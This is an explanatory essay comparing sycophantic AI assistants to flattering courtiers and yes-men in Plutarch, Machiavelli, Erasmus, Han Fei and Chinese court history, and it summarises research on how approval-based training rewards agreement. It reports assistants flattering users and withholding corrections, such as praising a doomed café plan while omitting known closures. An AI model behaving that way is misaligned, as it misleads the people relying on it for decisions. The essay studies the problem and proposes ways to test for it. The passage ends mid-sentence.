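# Flatterers and Yes-Men in the History of Advice, and What They Predict About Sycophantic AI

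## Why AI assistants are compared to flattering courtiers

AI sycophancy is the tendency of an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, to agree with, praise or validate its user more than the facts warrant. For more than two thousand years, writers on government have warned rulers about similar behavior in flatterers, who praise or agree to please, regardless of the truth, and in yes-men, advisers who tell their superiors what they already believe or want to hear. Several recent writers argue that anyone with a phone now has the kind of flatterers who once surrounded kings. If the comparison holds, the historical record of how flattery affected rulers is evidence of how assistants may affect their users.

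In an invented example of this behaviour, a woman tells an assistant that she plans to put her savings into a café because her street has none. A few messages earlier, she mentioned that two cafés there closed last year. The assistant replies that the idea is brilliant and that spotting the gap shows real business sense, but it doesn't mention the closures.

The same enthusiasm would have been fine if the café's prospects had been good. For this reason, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim, preference or view of themselves called for correction or resistance, in a Meta study titled *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Other researchers draw the line elsewhere. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that the term has no consistent definition. People use it for agreement with false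 claims, excessive praise and the withholding of corrective feedback, and the café answer comes close to doing all three.

Sycophancy also differs from ignorance. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked the assistants of that time to analyse famous poems that the user had credited to the wrong poet. They used only poems that the assistants could attribute correctly when asked, but the assistants frequently went along with the wrong name.

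### How training on approval produces agreement

To build an assistant, developers train a model on a very large body of text, then on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it does this for ChatGPT by having the model write responses to a prompt, rating them, and adjusting the model to produce more responses like those that scored well and fewer like those that scored badly. Part of the score is usually based on human choices. Raters pick the better of two answers to the same question, and the developer trains a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict their choices. The second model can then score answers that no person has read.

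When people rate AI answers by choosing between two of them, their choices can reward flattery. Sharma and colleagues studied 15,000 pairs of answers from a collection of such choices at the AI company Anthropic. They had a language model label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

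Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a leaning grows during training. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure above.) In an idealised version of it, training changes the model's chance of giving any particular answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

Here β stands for how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. Suppose a user's question reveals a false belief, agreeing answers score one point more than correcting ones, and β is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of each agreeing answer relative to each correcting answer by about 2.7. A model that agreed with the false belief 30% of the time before training will agree about 54% of the time after it. A model that agreed only 1% of the time will rise to just under 3%, so firm knowledge of the right answer gives considerable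 protection. In general, agreement grows exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of that exponential factor than the correcting ones.

Real reward models do score agreement above correction on some questions. Shapira and colleagues took a set of factual questions on which the user had pushed a wrong view, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the top-scoring answer out of many, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others. The same procedure can therefore teach a model to agree with users' mistakes on some questions and correct them on others.

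The bias toward agreement may depend on who rates the answers. People might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason matters, the bias should be worst when the person who asked the question also judges the answer. A prince judging his own advisers is in that position, and so is a ChatGPT user pressing the thumbs-up button. OpenAI added those button presses to the scores it used for a GPT-4o update, which it withdrew in April 2025 for flattering users. It thinks the button presses probably contributed to the flattery.

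The newest test of this account partly weakens it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the answers in three collections of human choices, then subtracted how often people chose the less agreeable answer from how often they chose the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and ties were the most common result in all three. The preference for agreement was often largest when the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was still 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between answers. It was slightly negative for such claims in Community Alignment, a collection designed to study diverse values across five countries. The researchers suspect that people judge answers differently in the two settings, with Arena voters picking whatever they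 personally like.

Even a weak preference for agreement can do damage, because training amplifies it. The preference also doesn't have to come from human raters, since developers use AI models as judges too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for appealing values such as supportiveness, and the instructions for "social harmony" were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained under instructions that stressed such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% under instructions that stressed their opposites. The researchers had chosen the twenty values for their likely effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how large the effect is in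 commercial products. The usual account, that people reward agreement and models learn to agree, is broadly right, but it makes people's preference for flattery seem stronger and more uniform than it is in the data.

### The authors who draw the comparison

In the TIME magazine essay *The Problem With AI Flattering Us*, *Huffington Post* founder Arianna Huffington (2026) compares AI models to courtesans, rather than courtiers, who used flattery to seduce and to gain status in royal courts. "Now we're all royals", she writes. She takes from Plutarch the idea that a flatterer passes for a friend, and argues that users think a conversation is about solving their problem, while for the AI "the point is endless engagement".

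The historian Elizabeth Stice draws the comparison from books of advice for princes. Her essay *Steering Clear of Sycophants*, published on the website Genealogies of Modernity, notes that Machiavelli and Erasmus, who agreed on very little, both warned princes against flatterers. Ordinary people had less need of the warning because hardly anyone flattered them. Now, Stice argues, AI gives them a sycophant that is always available and never tires. Stice also gives the most specific account of the damage. Praise inflates the prince's opinion of himself, and he makes bad decisions without a second thought or ignores obvious warnings. Eventually he sees everything as the flatterer does and follows when he should lead.

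A reader of Leiter Reports, a philosophy blog, wondered in a comment whether "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that grow in long conversations with a chatbot, is the same sort of thing as the madness of dictators who rename the months after themselves and their families. The comment ends, "Modern technology has made bootlicking affordable for the middle class". Another reader, much calmer, wrote that every professor and manager who needs honest feedback has this problem with flattery, and that the old rules still work: say plainly that you want the truth, thank people for corrections, and stay on guard.

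These sources are two essays and two blog comments, and none of them tests whether AI assistants cause the same harms as flattering courtiers. They also predict different harms: Huffington expects people to keep returning to whatever pleases them, Stice expects overconfidence, and the reader who brought up dictators expects a loss of contact with reality. Testing the comparison requires separating these harms.

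### Three ways flattery does harm

Suppose a king is planning a war that he cannot afford.

- **Withheld bad news:** the treasurer knows that the treasury is empty and does not tell him.
- **Inflated confidence:** the treasurer does tell him, but after years of praise the king is sure he will win before the money matters.
- **Selection of advisers:** the king dismisses the treasurer and listens to a man who says the war will pay for itself.

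The three cases need different remedies. A second, independent report on the treasury would end the first king's ignorance but wouldn't help the second king, who already has the figures. In the third case, it would help only until the king got rid of whoever wrote it.

They also call for different evidence about assistants. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes between language models echoing a user's false claim and heaping praise on the user whether or not the claim is true. Echoing a false claim keeps a correction from the user, which is a form of withholding bad news. Praise can accompany an accurate answer, and its danger is its effect on the user's confidence. Selection does not require a ruler's power to dismiss advisers, because a user can change assistants or stop asking friends. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*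 (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people rated flattering answers as higher in quality and were more willing to return to the model that gave them. Intending to return does not mean dropping other advisers, though it would be the first step.

### The objection that a model has no motive

Some scholars think the comparison fails because a flatterer wants something. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, trace the word "sycophant" to the Greek for someone who "shows figs", which probably meant an informer against illegal fig exporters. It later came to mean a false accuser, then a deceiver, and only in modern English a flatterer of the powerful. They argue that a sycophant was always a person acting for a purpose, so the word cannot apply to language models, which have "no interests, no concept of advantage, and no social goals". Modern usage supports them.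 Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, collected definitions from five popular dictionaries, and all five include self-seeking or the hope of getting something.

Germani and Spitale prefer to call the models complacent, meaning that they let the user's claims stand. They also worry that people who think of the model as a character with a vice may try to teach it better behaviour without changing the scoring system that rewarded agreement. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, keep the word "sycophancy" but accept that the AI kind differs from the human kind. They describe human sycophancy as deliberate social manoeuvring, and AI sycophancy as a product of training data, objectives and design choices that put agreement ahead of accuracy.

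Even if the model has no motive of its own, the company that makes it can hope to gain from flattery. A courtier's ambition makes his advice depend more on what pleases the king and less on the facts. Scoring answers by human approval has the same effect on questions where agreement scores higher. Cheng and colleagues observe that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy, since it drives engagement. Germani and Spitale largely accept this point. They allow that a company might deliberately exploit a model's agreeableness to keep its customers, and they describe complacent output as "an economically rational design outcome". The two sides now disagree mainly about where to put the blame.

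That reply has limits, though, because a company's interests are mixed. OpenAI says its main training signal had been holding sycophancy in check until the changes of April 2025 weakened it, so the company was rewarding both restraint and approval. Some philosophers also think sycophancy requires no motive. Cody Turner, in a talk listed by Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium*, treats AI sycophancy as a vice in Aristotle's sense. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle kept the word "flatterer" for people who please others for gain and used a different word, which suits an assistant rather well, for those who do it with no further aim.

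Whether the flatterer has a motive hardly affects the predictions about harm to the listener. The woman with the café plan lacks the same fact whether or not anything wanted to deceive her. Praise also seems to work without a motive. Du and colleagues cite studies in which people warmed to flattery from a computer even when they recognised it as insincere.

Other predictions do depend on motive. An ambitious courtier chooses which facts to hide, discredits his rivals and steers conversation towards chances to praise. Du and colleagues describe AI sycophancy as mostly reactive, appearing once the user has shown an opinion or a feeling. Histories of scheming flatterers are therefore a poor guide to assistants, and histories of whole courts that fell into the habit of agreeing are a better one. Motive also affects discounting, which means giving an adviser's approval less weight because the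 adviser is known to approve too readily. A king can discount his courtiers' praise because he knows they want offices and land. A user who believes that a machine wants nothing may take its praise at face value, which would make the flattery more dangerous.

### Differences between a court and a chat window

The most obvious difference between courtiers and AI assistants is fear. A courtier who contradicts a king may lose his post or his head, a risk an assistant doesn't face. If fear kept bad news from rulers, assistants should deliver much more of it than courtiers did, and when they don't, the cause must be their training.

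AI assistants also lack a courtier's fixed rank. Du and colleagues note that human flattery nearly always takes place within a hierarchy that both parties understand, while a user may treat the same assistant as a servant, an expert or a confidant within one conversation. Differences in rank could make an assistant's flattery either less or more harmful than a courtier's. Most users have far less power than a king, so one user's bad decision does less harm. But a king knew that his flatterers ranked below him, while a user may well think that the assistant knows more than they do, and so value its approval more. No one else hears the assistant's flattery either, whereas bystanders at court, as Du and colleagues point out, could see flattery and ridicule it.

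Stice is most impressed by AI assistants' constant availability, since a prince's flatterers had to sleep. Flatterers also had to study the prince before they could please him, whereas many assistants now receive a stored profile of the user with each question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile directly before the question. When the profile fitted the person asking, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to profiles, not how often real users encounter the problem.

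The last difference favours the user. Machiavelli thought that a prince who lets everyone tell him the truth loses their respect, so honest advice could harm the prince as well as the adviser. Someone who asks an assistant to find the holes in a plan loses nothing, and can ask without revealing which answer they hope for. The models respond to such signals. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, without any profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. Even the lower rate is about one message in seven, and the users with most to gain from asking for criticism may be the least likely to think of it. The Leiter Reports reader who recommended the old rules also warned that a model may start out sharply critical and drift back to praise.

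## What advice books for rulers say about flatterers

The people with most to gain from criticism are often the last to ask for it. Plutarch, a Greek biographer and essayist, blamed self-love in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* ("How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend", in Frank Cole Babbitt's 1927 translation). Writing around AD 100, he addressed the essay to Philopappus, a patron of the arts whose ancestors had been kings of Commagene, in what is now Turkey. The essay is mainly about the polished flatterer who wins a great man's confidence, rather than the hangers-on who sponged dinners from rich men.

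Plutarch, following Plato, says that love is blind towards whatever it loves, so a man who loves himself cannot judge himself. Everyone, he writes, is "his own foremost and greatest flatterer". A man has decided that he is generous, clever or brave long before an outsider flatters him, and the outsider only confirms it.

On this account, flattery does damage mainly by inflating confidence, and much less by keeping back reports about the treasury or the enemy's army. The flatterer works against the maxim "Know thyself" by leaving a man ignorant of his own faults and therefore unable to mend them. If Plutarch is right, flattery should also have the most effect on people who have half made up their minds. Someone who asks an assistant about a subject on which they have no opinion gives it little to confirm, unlike the woman with the café plan.

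### Plutarch's tests, tried on an AI assistant

Flatterers, like good friends, are pleasant and helpful and share our tastes. The cleverest even imitate a friend's bluntness. Plutarch therefore looks for behaviour that a flatterer cannot or will not copy.

One sign of a flatterer is that he changes to match each companion. The Athenian politician Alcibiades joked and kept racehorses at home, cropped his hair and took cold baths in Sparta, drank and fought in Thrace, and lived in luxury with the Persian governor Tissaphernes. At Syracuse, while Plato was in favour with the ruler Dionysius, so many courtiers drew geometrical figures in dust that it filled the palace. When Plato fell from favour, they went back to wine. The essay suggests testing a suspected flatterer by changing your own position. If you criticise a friend, he will say he never liked the man, and if you then change your mind,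 he will be delighted for you. If you tell him you are leaving public life and later say you are staying, he will call both decisions wise.

This test carries over best, and it is easier to run on an assistant than on a courtier, who remembers last week's conversation and may suspect a trap. With memory and stored profiles switched off, an assistant has no record of the other conversation. The woman can ask in one chat whether she should open the café, and in another whether she was right to drop the idea. If the assistant congratulates her both times, she can't use its praise to judge whether the café is a good idea. She should ask each question more than once, because the answers vary partly by chance. She should also compare the verdicts and ignore the tone, since it is harmless for an assistant to adapt its style, as when it explains a loan simply to a teenager and technically to an accountant.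 Passing the test doesn't show that a verdict is right, because an assistant that predicted failure for every café would also pass.

A friend, unlike a flatterer, will not serve dishonourable aims as readily as honourable ones. The Athenian general Phocion told Antipater, who then ruled Macedon, that Antipater could not have him as both friend and flatterer. A friend comes forward when a service involves expense or danger and makes excuses when it involves disgrace, while a flatterer does the opposite.

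Much of this advice fails with AI assistants. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, so an assistant may decline to help forge an invoice and still call a hopeless business plan inspired. A user therefore can't judge its praise by its refusals. The part about expense and danger fails completely, since no service exposes an assistant to either. Plutarch also distrusted people who were tireless and always eager for orders, but that standard would make every assistant a flatterer, even an honest one. His point that a friend joins an undertaking only after looking into it and judging it sound is still useful, because a user can watch whether an assistant examines a business plan before it starts drafting the lease.

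**Does the person appeal to passion or to reason?** Flatterers appeal to passion, telling an angry man to punish and a covetous man to buy. Strong emotion makes the flattery hard to notice, so Plutarch recommends watching small cases. When a man who has eaten too much wonders whether to skip the baths, his friend advises caution, but the flatterer drags him off to bathe and orders him a new dish. When another man wants to back out of a loan he promised, the flatterer reminds him how many people he has to feed.

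That last flatterer gives a decent reason. But assistants can produce tidy reasons for almost any course of action, so the presence of reasons shows very little. A pattern of reasons that always support what the user was already inclined to do is more revealing, but users can only see it if they are honest about their inclinations. Plutarch more or less concedes this when he says that we will notice the flatterer if we notice our own greed and cowardice. But the problem began with a lack of self-knowledge, so the test is least reliable for the people who most need it.

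Plutarch warns that a flatterer may be frank only about trivial faults. He keeps quiet while a man neglects his children and squanders his money, then flies into a rage over a badly placed piece of furniture. He sees a wretched piece of writing and complains that the paper is rough. The flatterers of one King Ptolemy, who liked to be thought learned, would argue with him until midnight about an obscure word, but none of them opposed his cruelty. Plutarch compares this to using a surgeon's lancet on the hair and nails of a man with tumours. A more dangerous trick is to accuse people of the opposite of their real fault. An Athenian hanger-on named Himerius scolded one of the worst misers in the city for extravagance, and said he feared to see him and his children begging. An AI assistant does the same when it tells a reckless investor he is being too hard on himself.

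An assistant that answers a request for criticism with notes on the café's logo and menu fails this test. The failure is significant, but the user can only detect it if she knows what the serious fault is. She can plant one, such as a rent higher than the likely takings, and see whether the assistant criticizes it. If it doesn't, she should ask directly whether the café can afford the rent. If the assistant then answers correctly, it was able to raise the problem but left it out, whereas a wrong answer may only mean that it is bad at accounts. Plutarch's readers did not need this second step, because any dinner guest would notice a host insulting his wife.

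Plutarch adds that flatterers can be recognized by how they treat a person's other friends. He compares them to a man who painted some cocks badly and told his servant to keep real cocks away from the picture, since flatterers keep real friends away. Medius, the chief flatterer at the court of Alexander the Great, taught his colleagues to slander freely, because a scar remains even after the wound heals. Plutarch blames such slanders for Alexander's destruction of Callisthenes, Parmenio and Philotas. Flatterers do this harm by influencing which advisers a ruler keeps, and it depends on a jealousy that AI assistants have no reason to share. A user can still check whether the assistant ever suggests talking to someone who has run a café.

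None of this means advisers should be harsh. Plutarch warns that people hurt by constant fault-finding run to flatterers, as water runs off a steep slope into a valley. A user who tells an assistant to be brutal may get a brutal tone and still hear nothing about the rent.

### Machiavelli's licensed advisers

Plutarch wrote for someone choosing his friends. A prince has less choice, because courts are full of flatterers. Machiavelli says in *The Prince* that a prince's only defence against them is to let people see that the truth does not offend him. But he warns in chapter 23 that people lose respect for a prince once everyone may tell him the truth.

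Machiavelli's solution is for the prince to choose a few wise men and let only them speak freely, and only on matters he raises. The prince questions them about everything, listens patiently, decides alone and then sticks to the decision. Each adviser should find that he does better the more freely he speaks. If the prince discovers that someone has kept the truth from him, he should show his anger, so that fear, which kept honest men silent in most courts, gives his advisers a reason to speak.

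Refusing all advice does not solve the problem either. The emperor Maximilian consulted nobody, yet he never got his own way. As soon as he began to carry out a plan, the men around him learned of it and obstructed it, and he gave in, undoing one day what he had done the day before.

Apart from the question of respect, the scheme describes the position of an AI assistant's user fairly closely, since an assistant is an adviser who speaks when spoken to. Machiavelli tells the prince to ask questions constantly because he saw the weakness in such an adviser. If the woman asks only for help naming her café, the assistant may discuss only names. It will mention the two closures if she asks about them, or if the developer has trained it to volunteer bad news.

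Machiavelli nearly withdraws this solution at the end of the chapter. He says a prince who is not wise will never be well advised, unless he happens to hand everything over to one very prudent man, who would soon take the state from him. If he had several advisers, each would give an opinion shaped by his own interests, and the prince would not know how to reconcile these opinions or see through them. Machiavelli concludes that good advice comes from the prince's wisdom, and not the other way round. So the scheme works for princes who can already tell good advice from bad. That is discouraging for anyone who consults an AI assistant because they don't know the subject. Consulting several assistants helps a little, since they are not competing for office, but assistants trained on similar ratings may all agree with the user for the same bad reason.

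Other Renaissance writers thought that an honest adviser could use charm. Daniel Kapust's *Flattery and the History of Political Thought* (2018), a useful modern guide to this literature, pairs Machiavelli with Baldassare Castiglione, who wrote *The Book of the Courtier*. In Demetris Tillyris's *Review of Flattery and the history of political thought* (2018), Castiglione's ideal courtier uses a pleasing manner to manipulate the prince into accepting hard lessons, while Machiavelli avoids ornament and wins attention by openly displaying his learning. An assistant that puts a kind sentence before a plain correction is following Castiglione. This does no harm if the reader takes in the correction, but a busy reader may stop at the kind sentence.

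### Erasmus and the prince's education

If good advice depends on a wise prince, someone has to teach him wisdom. In *The Education of a Christian Prince* (1516), Erasmus argues that most countries inherit their rulers rather than choose them, so education is the chief hope. He says it should begin in the cradle, before the boy realises he is a prince, and that his teachers must keep flatterers away from him until he has principles to help him resist them.

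They should also teach him how to respond to praise. If people call him "Father of his Country", he should take the title as a description of his duties. If an orator credits him with virtues he lacks, he should treat the speech as advice and try to acquire them. Erasmus also wanted courtiers who corrupted a young prince to be punished publicly, and in serious cases put to death, arguing that the law already hanged thieves for stealing small sums. If people found the idea too novel, he suggested taking a man already convicted of another capital crime and punishing him on the charge of flattery as well.

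The teachers this remedy requires are hard to find. Erasmus says that the prince's nurses, companions and ministers all flatter him, and that his tutor does so to get rich. Preachers phrase their reproaches as compliments, doctors agree with everything, and confessors, who could do the most good in private, look after their own interests. That leaves only teachers that cannot tell they are dealing with a prince, such as books and horses. Erasmus recommends books because a prince can learn from them what his friends would not dare to tell him. He also repeats a remark by the philosopher Carneades, which he found in Plutarch, that the sons of kings learn nothing properly except riding. Their teachers praise them and their wrestling partners let them win, but a horse does not know who is riding it and throws anyone who cannot ride.

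An AI assistant trained on approval behaves more like the wrestling partner than the horse, because the training teaches it to respond to signs of what the person wants to hear. A stored profile of the user gives it more of these signs. A spelling checker is closer to the horse, since it marks a king's mistakes and a clerk's alike. An assistant can still act somewhat like the horse when users give it no signs to go on, for instance by presenting their own business plan as a stranger's.

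Machiavelli and Erasmus addressed different harms, even where their advice seems to compete. Machiavelli wanted licensed advisers so that rulers would hear bad news, and Erasmus wanted princes educated so that flattery would not inflate their confidence. Elizabeth Stice, in the essay for Genealogies of Modernity, leans towards Erasmus and wants people in general to be educated with the care he gave to princes. Educating an assistant's users this way would be slow, and the café's owner would still need to hear about the closures.

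### Han Fei and the danger of being right

Chinese writers wrote about the problem from the adviser's side. Han Fei, a prince's counsellor in the third century BC, belonged to the Legalist school, which held that people are self-seeking and that a state needs strict, impartial laws. The book named after him, parts of which others may have written, has a chapter on the difficulties of persuasion. In *Han Feizi on How to Get Your Way with the Boss*, Peter Moody translates the chapter's best-known passage, which compares a ruler to a dragon that is gentle enough to ride but kills anyone who touches a patch of scales under its throat.

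Han Fei teaches honest officials to use a flatterer's techniques. The official first studies the ruler's character. He tells a cynical ruler how he will profit from a policy, and talks to a high-minded one about honour. If the ruler poses as high-minded but is greedy, the official talks about honour and hints at the profit.

His stories show why he thought they needed them. In one, from a translation of the *Han Feizi*, Duke Wu of Zheng means to attack the state of Hu. He marries his daughter to its lord, then asks his ministers which state to attack. When one of them names Hu, the duke has him executed for proposing war on a friendly state. The lord of Hu hears about it and drops his guard, and Zheng conquers him. In another, rain damages a rich man's wall, and both his son and an elderly neighbour warn him about thieves. After the burglary, the family praises the son's wisdom and suspects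 the neighbour. In a third, from *Difficulties in the way of persuasion*, W. K. Liao's version of the same chapter, a favourite called Mi Tzŭ gives his ruler the rest of a half-eaten peach. The ruler takes it as a sign of devotion, but years later, when he has tired of Mi Tzŭ, he takes it as an insult.

In each case, what happened to the speaker depended on the listener's plans or feelings, not on whether what was said was true. The stories explain why courtiers kept quiet, but they don't explain why an AI assistant does.

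Han Fei's advice to rulers applies much better to AI. He says a ruler who wants honest counsel must hide his preferences, because officials who know them will cater to them. An AI user can do this simply by wording a question neutrally. But Moody finds the scheme contradictory, because it works only if nobody can manipulate the ruler, yet it relies on good officials manipulating him into doing the right thing. Han Fei's skill did not save him when he went as an envoy to the king of Qin, who welcomed him at first, then imprisoned him at a minister's urging. He killed himself in prison.

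### Zhao Gao's deer and Wei Zheng's remonstrance

The king of Qin went on to conquer the rest of China. Under his son, the Second Emperor, power passed to a eunuch named Zhao Gao. Language Log's *Pointing at a deer and calling it a horse* quotes Burton Watson's translation of a story about him by the historian Sima Qian. Zhao Gao was planning treason and wanted to know which officials would obey him, so he presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the men around him what it was. Some kept silent, some agreed with Zhao Gao, and the rest said it was a deer. Zhao Gao quietly had those who had called it a deer prosecuted and put to death, and from then on the whole court feared him.

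Everyone in the story knows that the animal is a deer. The lie was useful because a man who would repeat something so plainly false would repeat anything. The officials who repeated it were courting Zhao Gao and failing the emperor, whom they were supposed to advise. Selecting advisers in this way led to the withholding of bad news, as in a sequel added by a reader of Language Log. When assassins came for the emperor, a minor eunuch helped him hide, and the emperor asked why the eunuch had never warned him about Zhao Gao. "If I told you earlier," the eunuch replied, "how could I still live to this day?"

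An assistant that accepts the wrong poet's name from a user, although it can supply the right one, does something that looks very similar. But it has no faction to join, so its agreement is not evidence about its loyalty. The story is also a little too neat. Sima Qian wrote about a century later, under the dynasty that replaced the Qin, and Amelia Ying Qin argues in *History and Lore* that another chapter of his history contains fabricated passages. This is a reason to treat his anecdotes with care, but it does not show that anyone invented the deer.

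In Chinese political thought, an official had a duty to correct his ruler, known in English as remonstrance. The best-known remonstrator is Wei Zheng, who served the Tang emperor Taizong in the seventh century. Wei had earlier worked for Taizong's elder brother and urged him to strike at Taizong first. Taizong killed the brother, took the throne and gave Wei a post as a critic. According to the Tang records, Taizong once asked what made a ruler clear-sighted or blind. Wei answered that a ruler sees clearly if he listens to many people and is blind if he trusts only one. His example of a blind ruler was the Second Emperor of Qin, who relied on Zhao Gao and had not heard that the empire was in revolt.

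The Tang government had censors to investigate the bureaucracy and remonstrating officials to criticise the emperor's decisions and conduct. Taizong ordered the remonstrating officials to attend when his chief ministers came to discuss policy, so that they could object before he had committed himself. Their job obliged them to speak and gave them a good excuse for doing so, and an emperor who punished them for it looked bad. They had no other protection, since the emperor appointed them and could demote, exile or kill them, and no court could overrule him.

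Wei's career shows how much this mattered. In one story, Taizong comes back from an audience swearing to kill Wei, whom he calls a peasant. The empress puts on her ceremonial robes and congratulates him, saying that only an enlightened ruler could have so honest a minister. Her skilful flattery calms him and saves Wei. When Wei died in 643, the emperor mourned him as a mirror in which he had seen his own faults. Soon afterwards he suspected Wei of having favoured a faction and had his memorial stone pulled down. Two years later, after a failed war in Korea, he said that Wei would have stopped him, and had the stone put back. The men who compiled these stories wanted later emperors to behave like Taizong, so they had reason to embellish them, though the story of the stone does him little credit.

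An AI company that trains its assistant to object to users' mistakes has created something like a remonstrating office. Fear cannot silence the assistant, but the company can retrain it to object less, and may be tempted to if customers prefer a more agreeable product. OpenAI's April 2025 update weakened this kind of check, though no one had decided to abolish it.

### Whether frankness requires risk

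All these advisers took for granted that honesty was dangerous. The Greeks used the word parrhesia, or frank speech, for telling an unwelcome truth to someone who could punish the speaker for it. Michel Foucault's Berkeley lectures, *Discourse and Truth* (1983), made the danger part of the definition. A grammar teacher who tells children the truth is not using parrhesia, because he risks nothing. A philosopher uses it when he tells a tyrant that tyranny is unjust, and so does a man who risks a friendship by criticizing his friend's behavior. The speaker is always weaker than the listener, so a king cannot use parrhesia. The speaker must also be offering criticism that he was free to withhold.

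By this definition an assistant, like the grammar teacher, cannot be frank, however often it disagrees. Bernard Harcourt's *Introducing The Courage of Truth* describes Foucault's lectures of the following year, in which a frank speaker must at least risk the relationship with the listener. The company behind an assistant does run that risk, because a customer who dislikes being corrected may leave.

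Whether an assistant needs to be frank in this sense depends on what purpose the risk served. Foucault says that if anything proved a speaker's sincerity, it was his courage. A tyrant could not always check what a philosopher told him, but he could see the danger the philosopher might face for saying it. That risk was useful evidence about the speaker when better evidence was lacking. A user who can test an assistant by reversing the question or planting a flaw in the plan has better evidence.

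Foucault also found an ancient way of getting honest criticism that didn't require the critic to be brave. Plutarch wanted the truth-teller to be a friend, but Galen, a physician of the second century AD, preferred a stranger who neither loved nor hated you and so had nothing to gain by pleasing you. The stranger should have a good reputation and at least as much money as you, since a poorer man would have a reason to flatter. You were to question him first, and to be suspicious if he congratulated you. A good many AI assistants would fail this test. Training on approval gives them the kind of incentive to please that the stranger's wealth was meant to remove, even though they are nobody's friend and don't want your money.

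In Foucault's account, the listener also needs courage to accept a hurtful truth, and changing how the adviser behaves can't supply that courage. Foucault also remarks that he never came across a Greek truth-teller who doubted that he had the truth. Modern readers can't be so sure that an adviser is right. An assistant may firmly contradict its user and be wrong, which will leave a user who has learned to prize disagreement worse off.

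*Flattery, Truth-telling, and Social Theory* also distinguishes frank speech that citizens use freely to criticise power from frank speech that serves power, as in Machiavelli's scheme, where advisers answer when the ruler asks. An AI assistant's honesty is of the second kind because it serves whoever is asking. That is enough for the café, but an Athenian would also have wanted the freedom to criticise power.

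### How far to trust the advice books

These writers knew courts firsthand. Machiavelli had spent fourteen years as an official and diplomat in Florence, and Erasmus counted himself among Prince Charles's entourage. They agree on much, despite writing centuries apart and in very different states. Some of that agreement is copying, as when Erasmus took the example of the horse from Plutarch's essay, which he had translated. The Chinese texts are stronger evidence because they were written without Greek influence, and they too describe officials who learn what the ruler wants and supply it.

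But advisers wrote these books, and advisers use the word "flatterer" for their rivals. Machiavelli had lost his post when the Medici returned to power, and he dedicated *The Prince* to one of them. Erasmus opens his book by telling Charles that he needs nobody's advice and surpasses Alexander the Great in good fortune. Erasmus then says that no one can suspect him of flattery, because the prince is too young to have done much that anyone could praise. The charge of flattery could also be purely a tactic. Kapust has a chapter on the debates over ratifying the American constitution. Tillyris relates that the constitution's supporters accused their opponents of flattering local prejudice, and the opponents accused the supporters of promising a romantic future of greatness and empire.

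Kapust doubts that flattery is always bad. He separates cunning flatterers, who are out for gain, from dependent ones, who praise the powerful because their own position is precarious. Tillyris is not fully persuaded, and points out that of the writers in Kapust's book, only Bernard Mandeville, an eighteenth-century satirist of self-interest, seems to think flattery is a good thing. That near-unanimity is less impressive given that courtiers who did well out of flattery had no reason to publish a treatise on it.

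The books are strongest on how flatterers behave, because their writers had watched them, and a reader can try Plutarch's tests without trusting Plutarch. They are much weaker on consequences. Erasmus says he has never read of a great tyranny in which flatterers did not play the leading parts, but he does not ask how many good reigns had just as many flatterers. Chroniclers look for people who encouraged a disaster, but nobody investigates the flatterers of a king who won. Machiavelli says that courts are full of flatterers. He apparently means all courts, and if so, the presence of flatterers cannot explain why some princes lost their states and others kept them. Something else must have differed, perhaps how much of the praise the prince believed, or whether he still received any honest reports.

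## Mathematical models of yes-men

In a mathematical model of advice, economists state what each person knows and wants, then work out what each would do. Unlike a chronicle, the model lets a reader change how much praise a ruler believes while keeping the rest of his court the same.

### Paying a worker to be right

Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that a firm can produce yes-men even if nobody in it is vain. Suppose a firm asks a worker to estimate how many customers a new shop would attract. A better estimate takes more effort, so the firm would like to pay more for it. But nobody will know the true number in time, so the firm can judge the estimate only by comparing it with the supervisor's opinion.

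The firm therefore pays more when the two are close. This is a reasonable rule, because both people are trying to estimate the same thing, and a careful worker will land near a competent supervisor more often than a lazy one. The trouble is that the worker also picks up hints about what the supervisor thinks. He earns most by predicting her opinion, and his best prediction uses the hints as well as the evidence:

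report = (1 − k) × own evidence + k × what he thinks the supervisor believes

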